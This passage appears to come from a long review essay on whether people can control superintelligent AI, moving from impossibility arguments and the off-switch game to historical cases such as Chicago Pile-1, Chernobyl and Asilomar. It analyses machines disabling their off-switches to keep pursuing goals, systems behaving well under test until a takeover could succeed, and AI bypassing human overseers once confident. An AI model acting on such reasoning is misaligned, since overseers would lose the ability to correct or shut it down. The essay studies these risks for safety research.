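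Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI to supervise another also fails, because a supervisor able to judge a general AI must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor. But the supervisor doesn't have to be general if the AI must supply a proof of safety before it acts. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program can do it. The preprint also describes this arrangement and its drawback, which is that the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

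Testing offers no certainty either. For any finite set of tests, there is a possible system that passes them all and misbehaves on the next input. The preprint shows that this problem can persist indefinitely as the system changes and more tests are added. Gumbau Mezquita says that whether any actual AI behaves this way is an empirical question.

### "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy makes a wider case that does not depend on the halting problem. He offers a proof that explicit control, under which a machine does exactly what it is told, is impossible. A machine given the order "Disobey!" has to disobey in order to obey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order said. He compares this order to the sentence "This sentence is false" and distinguishes it from an order that nobody can fulfil, such as drawing a four-sided triangle.

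The argument is valid, but it shows only that nobody can comply with every imperative sentence. A sergeant's soldiers can't obey the order "Disobey!" either, and he still controls them. If control means reliably achieving attainable goals, their inability to obey that order doesn't reduce his control, because the order couldn't have achieved any goal.

Yampolskiy also argues against delegated control, where the machine decides what is good for people. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should carry out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that it would then serve an improved humanity that does not exist, with values so foreign that present people would have to be replaced or rewired. He thinks a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values would not be very useful. But a doctor who shares her patient's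 wish to recover is still useful, because she knows more medicine. Nobody knows what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is a good reason for caution but does not prove that their values would be alien to us.

The rest of Yampolskiy's case collects limits from other fields, on the principle that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving another known to be unsolvable. In one example, from Ashby, a thermostat detects a disturbance only through the temperature change it is supposed to prevent. If it prevented every change, it would get no information and could not work, so it can never be perfect. Such limits count against controlling AI only if people need perfect control, so the argument depends on Yampolskiy's claim that partial safety is worthless where extinction is possible.

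He also quotes a supposed theorem that matters more in practice than the others. Even if someone built an AI and proved it safe, someone else could strip out the safety and distribute the altered copy so widely that nobody could recall it. Controlling one machine therefore does not ensure control of the rest. But the argument assumes that the distributor succeeds, and other people may be able to stop him.

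### Must the controller be cleverer?

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to show from definitions alone that humans cannot control a superintelligence. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any human. To control it, some human would have to limit what it can do, and whoever does that must be at least as intelligent as it is. That human would then be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

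The argument depends on the premise that only an equal or superior intelligence can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick discusses a well-known difficulty for this premise, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite into a leaf, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains. The fungus controls the ant without outwitting it, even though the ant is more intelligent.

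Rudnick replies that the premise is only about superintelligences, so an example about an ant cannot refute it. But then the premise needs some reason to think that superintelligences are different. Rudnick admits that the true reason is unknown, and offers an analogy with chess. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game without being at least as good at chess, and Rudnick compares controlling a superintelligence to winning such a game with the whole world as the board. But the makers of a machine don't have to play a fair game, because they decide what it starts with. Even a grandmaster will lose to a moderate player if he has to begin without his queen and both rooks. Whether the makers of a superintelligence could give themselves a big enough advantage is an empirical question, and the argument was supposed to work from definitions alone, without having to answer it.

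Rudnick takes two other objections more seriously. The first is that people might give an AI a goal while it is still weak, and it might keep that goal as it improves. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse to press a button that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want to kill now. The second is that a superintelligence might agree to a limit that people ask for. In both cases, people would have limited something more intelligent than themselves.

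Rudnick answers that this would not be "significant" control, which has to last as long as the machine does. The goal would last only while the machine wanted to keep it, and even a cosmic ray could change it by flipping a bit in the machine's memory. This fairly describes how fragile such control would be, but it does not show that control is logically impossible. The goal might last as long as the machine, and people would then have had significant control. Rudnick says that nobody can know in advance that it will last. That is an argument about what people can know, and by this standard they do not control anything that a cosmic ray could damage.

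### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy criticizes AI safety research for assuming that the control problem is solvable when nobody has rigorously shown that it is. He says it is standard practice in computer science to check that a problem is solvable before working on it. Actual practice is less strict. Mathematicians, for example, often work for decades on problems that may have no solution, and they find out whether one exists by trying to solve them.

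Yudkowsky replied, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes at length, that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every approach anybody could ever try, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky compared it to the claims that people could never build a heavier-than-air flying machine or go to the Moon. He still thought the problem might be beyond human ability, but considered it more likely that the problem was solvable and would remain unsolved when it mattered.

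The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, adds that well-defined problems about algorithms usually turn out within ten years to be either solvable or provably impossible. Early failures are therefore weak evidence that a problem is impossible, but that evidence gets stronger as the years pass. Christiano made his observation at least six years ago.

Yudkowsky also suggested that a proof of impossibility might show, for instance, that no AI can modify itself many times while its goals stay knowably stable and the total chance of failure stays low. None of the theorems above shows anything like this, because none of them deals with probabilities. They rule out a universal guarantee, meaning a method that reaches the right verdict on every possible AI. They leave open whether developers can build a particular AI they can control, how likely that control would be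 to fail, and how much useful work a cautious guard would have to block.

Anyone who says that controlling a superintelligence is impossible has to prove it, and so far nobody has. But the lack of a proof does not justify building a superintelligence on the assumption that people will control it, just as the error of those who called flying machines impossible in 1890 would not have justified carrying passengers then. Anyone who wants to build one on that assumption needs a separate reason to believe that people will be able to control it.

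## Arguments that control fails in practice when the system is more capable than its makers

Even if controlling a superintelligence is possible in principle, it may be too hard for the people who build one. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* makes this case in four parts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI newsletter November 2025* (2025), the study left him "more convinced than ever" that people would not have meaningful control of a superintelligence on the current path of development.

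1. Control is adversarial. People who impose limits on a superintelligence enter a conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they will lose whatever limits they start with.
2. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think so much faster and more deeply than people that their control over it would be impossible or meaningless.
3. Developers race each other, firms come under economic pressure to delegate work to AI, and some systems may spread on their own. All this undermines strong controls.
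4. A system only modestly better than people could improve itself in several ways, so superintelligence may arrive long before anyone has the means to control it.

Aguirre concludes that whoever wins the race to superintelligence would not possess it for long, if at all. He thinks people would lose control of even a friendly superintelligence. He accepts that there may be a safe technical route, in which developers build formally verified systems with extreme care and expand their abilities gradually, but he objects that this would require reversing current priorities almost completely.

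### Why a machine might resist shutdown

It isn't obvious why a machine would come into conflict with people. Samuel held that machines have no will, and others have since argued that an AI will not resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro disagreed in 2008. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that he thought self-preservation would be an instrumental goal, which a machine pursues because it helps with whatever else it is trying to do. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, makes the same point by saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

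Suppose a robot's only aim is to deliver coffee, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It will succeed 95% of the time if it leaves the switch alone, and every time if it disables the switch first. The same is true of a robot that cures diseases or makes paper clips. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that for most final goals it also helps to keep one's present goals, become more intelligent and acquire resources. A machine that does these things may come into conflict with people who want to change its goals or need the same resources, even if harming them is not one of its goals.

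The robot's choice also depends on what happens if it tampers with the switch. If its owner would catch it one time in ten and take it apart, tampering lowers its chance of success to 90%, so it does better to leave the switch alone. But this threat deters only machines that people can catch.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents in conflict often settle into arrangements in which neither side subjugates or destroys the other. This is plausible when both sides are strong, but Aguirre claims that people would not be. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, thinks more work is needed to show that radical human disempowerment is likely. Omohundro's reasoning implies that any system that plans ahead towards a fixed goal has a motive to resist, but it doesn't show how often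 real systems will fit that description or how often their resistance would succeed.

An obvious remedy is to make a machine indifferent to being switched off, but this is hard to do. *The shutdown problem* (2024), an article in *Philosophical Studies*, considers how to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Its three theorems suggest that agents satisfying some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when they must give something up to do so. For example, a machine has a reason to stop people from pressing the button if its designers make shutdown worth less to it than carrying on, and a reason to press the button itself if they make shutdown worth more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to balance these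 incentives produced, at best, a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to override a machine as an obstacle to almost any goal the machine might have, but discusses two approaches that could avoid the problem. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that repeated interruptions don't distort what certain learning algorithms eventually learn, though this guarantee holds only in the limit of long training. The other approach is to make the machine uncertain about its own goal, so that it has a reason to listen to people.

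### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this approach as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but, unlike her, does not know how much the action is worth to her.

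Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −8 to her, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. If she judges perfectly, its choices have these expected values:

| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |

The robot does best by waiting, because the human will stop the action whenever it is bad. It doesn't need an instinct of obedience to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

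People make mistakes, so suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 10(1 − e) − 0.5 × 8e = 5 − 9e. This is more than 1, the value of acting at once, only if e is below 4/9, or about 0.44. The robot should therefore defer even to someone who is right only slightly more often than a coin toss.

But suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 8 = 9.82, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 9.98e. Deferring wins only while e is below about 0.008, so even someone who is right 99 times out of 100 is no longer reliable enough. In general, if the action is good with probability p, and is worth G if good and −L if bad, a robot that would otherwise act should defer only while

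(1 − p) × L × (1 − e) > p × G × e

The left side is the harm the robot expects the human to prevent, and the right side is the benefit it expects her to block by mistake.

A machine thus has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain, which may happen as it learns about people. AI theorists call this the problem of fully updated deference. If the machine's certainty is justified, bypassing the human loses little, because even a perfect human would add only 0.08 to the expected value in the example. But if its certainty is mistaken, perhaps because its designers gave it the wrong starting beliefs, it bypasses a human who might have caught the mistake.

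Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently from this example. Their human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and the chance of error falls roughly exponentially as the loss from a mistake grows. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

E[π′] is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers if Δ is positive, which requires the robot to be uncertain enough and the human's judgment to be good enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. If the robot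 has no doubt and the human is fallible, deferring is never optimal, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also shows. In that case, the value of deferring is a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the better of the two.

The assumption that people err less when more is at stake may not hold for a superintelligence. People are most likely to misjudge plans too complicated for them to follow, and such plans may have very high stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Adults overseeing a superintelligence may be as poorly placed as the toddler to judge when to switch it off.

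Designers can't solve this by making the machine as doubtful as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more doubtful than the evidence justified deferred more readily but was less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn what the human wants only from how she uses the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

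### Neth's objection

Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two further reasons why such a machine might not defer. One is that it may not value learning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation, provided that he maximises expected utility and is certain to update his beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real machine will at best approximate it, and a sophisticated one would know that its updating might fail. Designers might also want a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine may sometimes refuse information because it might be misleading.

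Neth's other reason is that people's answers may not reveal what they want. In his example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking first is worth 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel, and it is then worth 45 on average (0.9 × 45 = 40.5). Asking loses this small advantage if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. A higher error rate than that is plausible, because people lie about their preferences, even to themselves.

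Rob would still gain from hearing the human's answer if he could ignore it afterwards, but deferring means giving up that freedom. Neth therefore thinks the off-switch game conflates wanting to learn from people with letting them decide. The game was also supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. But once human answers can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its starting beliefs about human preferences, which are presumably just as hard to specify.

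Neth argues that even a machine that nearly always defers may not be good enough, because a single refusal might do irreversible harm, and nobody has given good reasons to think refusals would be extremely rare. He doesn't show that they would be common, so his objection defeats the guarantee without showing that the approach is useless. He also notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility, so both the theorem and his objection may be about a kind of machine that developers aren't building.

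In the model, the human also knows exactly what the proposed action is worth, which is unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) instead gives both the human and the machine private information. The machine may then suspect that the human refused because they had not seen something. This suspicion will sometimes be correct, so it is hard to design a machine that never acts on it.

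### One attempt

If no design comes with a guarantee, developers have to rely on tests. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that tests cannot remove the danger. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but at some point they will apply them to a system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct the mistake, so the methods have to work the first time they are used on such a system.

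Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might solve the problem with enough attempts, but they worry that a takeover would end the attempts. Suppose a method that worked on weak systems has a 90% chance of working on a strong one. There is then a 10% chance of losing control for good, whereas with most inventions engineers can respond to a failure by building another prototype.

A strong system can also gain more by misbehaving than a weak one can. A weak system that has bad aims and understands its position has a reason to behave well until misbehaving would succeed. If systems with good aims and systems with bad aims would both be certain to pass a test, a pass gives developers no evidence about which kind they have built.

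A common reply is that abilities grow gradually. The strongest system that is too weak to take over may then closely resemble the weakest one that is strong enough, so a method that worked on the first will probably work on the second. This reply is convincing about abilities if they do grow in small steps, which the fourth part of Aguirre's case denies. It is less convincing about motives, because a small gain in ability could turn a hopeless takeover into a promising one. But systems may misjudge their own strength and try too early, and developers could then learn from the failed attempt.

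How capable a system must be to overcome human control also depends on the defences it faces. A system that could defeat poorly defended computers and institutions might fail against better ones, especially if other AI systems were helping to protect them. People could therefore get more than one attempt at controlling such a system. To keep this advantage, they would have to strengthen their defences at least as fast as the systems improved.

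Critics of the book complain that it relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. The criticism is partly fair when applied to the book's confident prediction that everyone will die. But the single-attempt argument requires only that some failures would be irreversible and that tests on weaker systems might miss them.

### A loyal machine and its slow owner

Aguirre's second argument is meant to hold even if the machine has exactly the right aims. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes its central analogy, which he calls "quite persuasive". A chief executive lives at one-fiftieth the speed of his company. While he sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. His staff mean well, but they can't wait that long for an answer, so they find ways to proceed without him.

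A factor of 50 may be too low, since Aguirre's earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* says that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. On his website, Aguirre imagines a more extreme case, a loyal AI whose creator is a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and the AI can ask it one question a week, but the AI will have to decide almost everything else itself.

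The slow executive may still achieve many of the goals he sets, but he has difficulty revising them. During a one-hour meeting about a new plan, the company does 50 more hours of work on the old one. Wiener described this problem with fast machines, and it remains even when the machine readily obeys.

But the owner of a machine, unlike the executive, can slow it down by making it wait for approval before any important step. These pauses remove much of the speed that made the machine attractive, and a competitor may not require them. The speed gap is therefore partly a choice, and Aguirre needs his argument about competition to show that people will wrongly choose speed.

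The gap in understanding also depends on design. Trained models are hard to read, but other kinds of program are much easier, so AI is not inherently opaque. Aguirre's concession about formally verified systems supports this. But nobody has shown that a readable system could do everything an opaque one can. Readability would help people find hidden aims, but it would not remove the difference in speed. Even if the slow executive were allowed to read every document in his company, he might have time for only a few.

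Other AI systems could do the reading for him. An older Future of Life Institute article on the researcher Benja Fallenstein's work describes the hope that early smarter-than-human systems could take over the design of safer ones, but adds that this works only if people can trust the research. The plan is therefore circular in the same way as Good's proviso about a docile machine.

Small steps would make the plan less circular. People could check a system slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help check the next, and continue from there. The overseers would run as fast as the systems they watched, which answers much of the argument from speed. Errors would still add up. A chain of 20 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, has about an 82% chance of succeeding at every step. The steps may not be independent, either, because an overseer and a system trained in the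 same way may share a blind spot. Experiments have generally found that oversight gets less reliable as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over economies, states and other institutions.

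Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. A firm pays its workers because it needs their labour, and a government that relies on citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. These reasons become weaker if AI does the work better and more cheaply. Even if each firm or ministry fully controls its own AI and has sensible grounds for replacing people with it, people as a whole may lose their influence without anyone intending it.

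*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out one version of this process. AI becomes capable enough for wide use and displaces people from paid work, until many can no longer afford what they need to survive. No single system or event causes the harm, so switching off any one system would not stop it. Much of the effort to prevent it would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs.

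People without jobs could still have some power through property and votes. Pensioners and shareholders live on income they don't work for, and voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. But property and votes are worth something only while the state respects them, and it might have less and less reason to. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this loss of power is inevitable. They call for limiting the growth of AI's influence and strengthening people's own, but expect this to take international coordination and major social reforms.

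*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they combine human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. This needs an explanation, because people who lose their wages also buy less, and they may vote against the technology while their votes still count. Either reaction could slow AI down before the loss of influence became irreversible. But people would have to notice early enough, which is harder when each step looks like an ordinary business decision.

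### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, reject the view of AI behind most of these arguments. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They expect AI to affect the economy slowly, because organisations take time to adopt new methods. They regard "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, as an incoherent idea that confuses capability with power. In their view, people are powerful because they use tools, not because of raw intelligence.

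On this view, people can control AI in many ways that do not depend on aligning it or approving every decision. *AI as Normal Technology* lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, least privilege and formal verification. A circuit breaker automatically halts a system when a measurement passes a limit, so it can act faster than a person. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in charge as their work changes. In his slides *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, and he compares the change to the Industrial Revolution.

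A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford supports part of this view. It argues that advanced AI need not be an agent that transforms itself, because learning and competence are separable. For example, a system might excel at designing medicines without learning anything further or pursuing its own projects. People could then have many highly capable systems without facing a single opponent. But this describes what developers could build, and they are also building agents, which are useful because they can act with little supervision.

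The distinction between intelligence and power is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine could do anything, but a weaker one to Aguirre. If human power comes from using tools, an AI agent that can use tools has access to the same source of power. It may also gain access that nobody meant to give it, by persuading people or breaking into computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their discussion of how people and AI would divide the work does not apply to superintelligent AI, as *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, points out. Their case for lasting human control therefore depends on the prediction that no such system will appear. If that prediction is wrong, some of their methods might still help, but Narayanan and Kapoor would need a new argument that people could rely on those methods.

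For systems short of superintelligence, how much usefulness these controls sacrifice matters more than whether they are possible. An assistant that can read a company's email but not send any is safer than one that can do both, but it can't close a sale. Least privilege works only as long as people are willing to give up what the system could do with more permissions.

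## What earlier technologies show about human control

If AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, the record of earlier technologies should show how well people can expect to control it. People have constrained some of the technologies they created, but not all of them. The record is most useful for showing what the successes depended on.

### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942, physicists led by Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor in a rackets court under the football stands at the University of Chicago. A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, stays level if k is exactly 1 (the critical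 point), and grows if k is above 1.

How fast it grows depends on how long a generation lasts. If the average neutron lifetime is l seconds, then n neutrons become kn neutrons after l seconds, so they increase at a rate of (k − 1)/l per second. The time the power takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, is the reactor's period:

period = l / (k − 1)

*CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on a Canadian type of reactor, gives figures for the neutrons from uranium-235. Fission releases 99.35% of them at once, and these prompt neutrons have a lifetime of about 0.001 seconds. The fragments of the split nuclei emit the other 0.65% almost 13 seconds later on average. The average lifetime of all the neutrons is therefore 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds.

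At k = 1.001, the period would be 1 second with prompt neutrons alone, but delayed neutrons lengthen it to 85 seconds. Over one minute, the formula gives a rise by a factor of about 10²⁶ without delayed neutrons and a doubling with them. The *Lecture 19 notes* from a Brigham Young University course assume a shorter prompt lifetime and get a 117-fold rise in one second without delayed neutrons, compared with 1.2% with them.

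The delayed neutrons, though few, can slow the whole reaction because it cannot grow without them. Out of every 100 neutrons, 99.35 are prompt. When k is 1.001, 100 neutrons lead to only 99.45 new prompt ones, which is too few to replace the original 100, so the power can rise only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. This remains true while k × 99.35 is less than 100, which requires k to be below about 1.0065. Above that limit the reactor is "prompt critical", and the reaction can grow on prompt neutrons alone.

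Fermi's team could also predict the critical point before reaching it. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously. While k is below 1, each one starts a chain that dies out after 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, or 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. The readings from a counter inside the pile therefore rise steeply well before the reaction can sustain itself.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report kept secret until 1951, describes how the team predicted when the pile would reach the critical point. As they added layers of graphite and uranium, they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the neutron reading. The result had to fall to zero at the critical point, where the reading would become infinite. It was 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36, 52 at layer 47 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two values reaches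 zero between layers 55 and 56, and Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56. A line through the values at layers 36 and 47 reaches zero at layer 53, so an estimate made at layer 47 would have been safely early.

The team stopped building at layer 57. Any one of the strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, was enough to keep the reaction from starting. Magnets held two safety rods outside the pile. If the measured intensity rose too high, the magnets would release the rods and weights would pull them in. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from 1 to the prompt critical limit, and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. Fermi found it "rather easy" to hold the intensity steady by hand, moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure.

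This took good engineering and much preparation. In a recollection published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Fermi said that the physicists had first built and tested thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction. But they were also lucky. Nobody had designed the delayed neutrons, and without them the pile's period would have been less than two seconds, too short for anyone to control it by hand.

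Approval for running the experiment in a city was informal. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says the scientists could not be sure of controlling the reaction, although Fermi had assured them that an accident was very unlikely. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory, did not ask the university's president for permission. He later explained that the president could not have judged the hazards and would have had to say no, and that this would have been the wrong answer.

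### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine passed the prompt critical point, which Fermi's pile had stayed well below. *CANDU Fundamentals* reports an estimate that k rose about 0.025 beyond that point. With a prompt lifetime of 0.001 seconds, this gives a period of 0.04 seconds. The power rose from a low level to an estimated 100 times full power in less than two seconds, and even very fast protective systems need about a second to take effect.

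The crew at Chernobyl had switched off several safety systems for a test and brought the reactor into an unstable state. The reactor's design added to the danger, because the chain reaction strengthened as the cooling water turned to steam. In that state, pressing the emergency shutdown button helped cause the explosion, because the graphite tips of the control rods entered the core first and briefly raised the power in its lower part.

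The reactors at Chicago and Chernobyl obeyed the same equation. People can control nuclear fission only within certain limits, provided that they know those limits and stay inside them. A better design can widen the limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency notes that operators of TRIGA research reactors make them prompt critical on purpose. This is safe because k falls as the special fuel heats up, which ends the pulse before anyone could react.

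### Would the air catch fire?

Unlike Fermi, who could approach the critical point one layer at a time, the designers of the atomic bomb could not test in steps whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. According to Bethe, the physicist Edward Teller raised the question in 1942 with a small group in Berkeley. Heat from the bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to go and tell Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

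Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere in a report of August 1946, a year after the first test. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, and a fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated it. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst one. Only bombs far bigger than any then under consideration could make air that hot, and the air would then also lose energy in another way, which would widen the margin. Still, the report ends by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

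The odds that Compton supposedly accepted are much less certain than this calculation. They come from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and seems to be a slip. Neither article points to a calculation that yields either number. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that Compton had never seen the calculations. The story is therefore weak evidence that anyone in charge knowingly accepted a chance of three in a million.

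Soon after the war, *Time* reported Bethe telling a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere seemed "extremely unlikely". In the 1970s he insisted that it had never been a matter of probability and was "simply impossible". Both statements can be reasonable. Either the laws of physics allow the air to burn or they don't, but anyone deciding whether to explode a bomb must also consider that the physicists may have made a mistake. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions had then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Bomb designers did make serious mistakes about other reactions, including those in the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* says that test yielded about fourteen megatons instead of the expected four to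 six.

The planet's survival is not much evidence that the calculation was sound, since nobody would be here to discuss it if the air had burned. Independent checks are better evidence. In a 1946 article later reposted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (2020) based his argument on stars, where comparable reactions are extremely slow even under more favourable conditions. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite the oceans, even if they had twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do.

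### The Asilomar conference

In 1974 biologists paused certain experiments because they could not do a calculation of this kind. They had just learned to combine DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes one fear, that genes inserted into a common gut bacterium might enable it to transmit cancer. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for the voluntary pause in July, and it lasted until February 1975, when researchers from many countries met at Asilomar in California to decide whether and how to resume.

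Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, say openly that ignorance compelled them to be cautious. Most experiments could go ahead, but the containment had to match the estimated risk:

| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
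| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be much more harmful than the original | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that may create airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Organisms that might cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms whose effects could be severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, bacteria rigorously tested for inability to spread |

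The conference advised against some experiments at any containment level then available. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The weakened bacteria were the most important of these precautions. A bacterium that can't survive outside the laboratory does little harm if it escapes, even when a worker has forgotten a rule. Berg and colleagues expected such bacteria to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and told researchers to test them before relying on them. Weakening the bacteria is a constraint in the strict sense, because it doesn't depend on how the organism behaves or on anyone watching it.

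The conference wanted the rules to be strict at first and to change as knowledge improved, and they did. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, began to relax them in 1978, and by the early 1980s had exempted most experiments from the strict requirements. No known epidemic resulted. Containment may not be the reason, because the feared organisms may never have been very dangerous, but the rules gave researchers time to find out.

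Several circumstances made this restraint possible. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on public funding bodies that could impose conditions. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. According to Berg and colleagues, the techniques had no practical application yet, so nobody was giving up a profitable product. Most importantly, the researchers had a technical solution, so they could end the pause without first settling how great the danger was. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that the implications for other technologies are controversial. A pause is much harder to keep when rival companies would lose money by waiting and there is no technical solution like the weakened bacteria.

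### Collingridge's dilemma

The Asilomar scientists acted before they knew whether they needed to. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why acting early is so difficult. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

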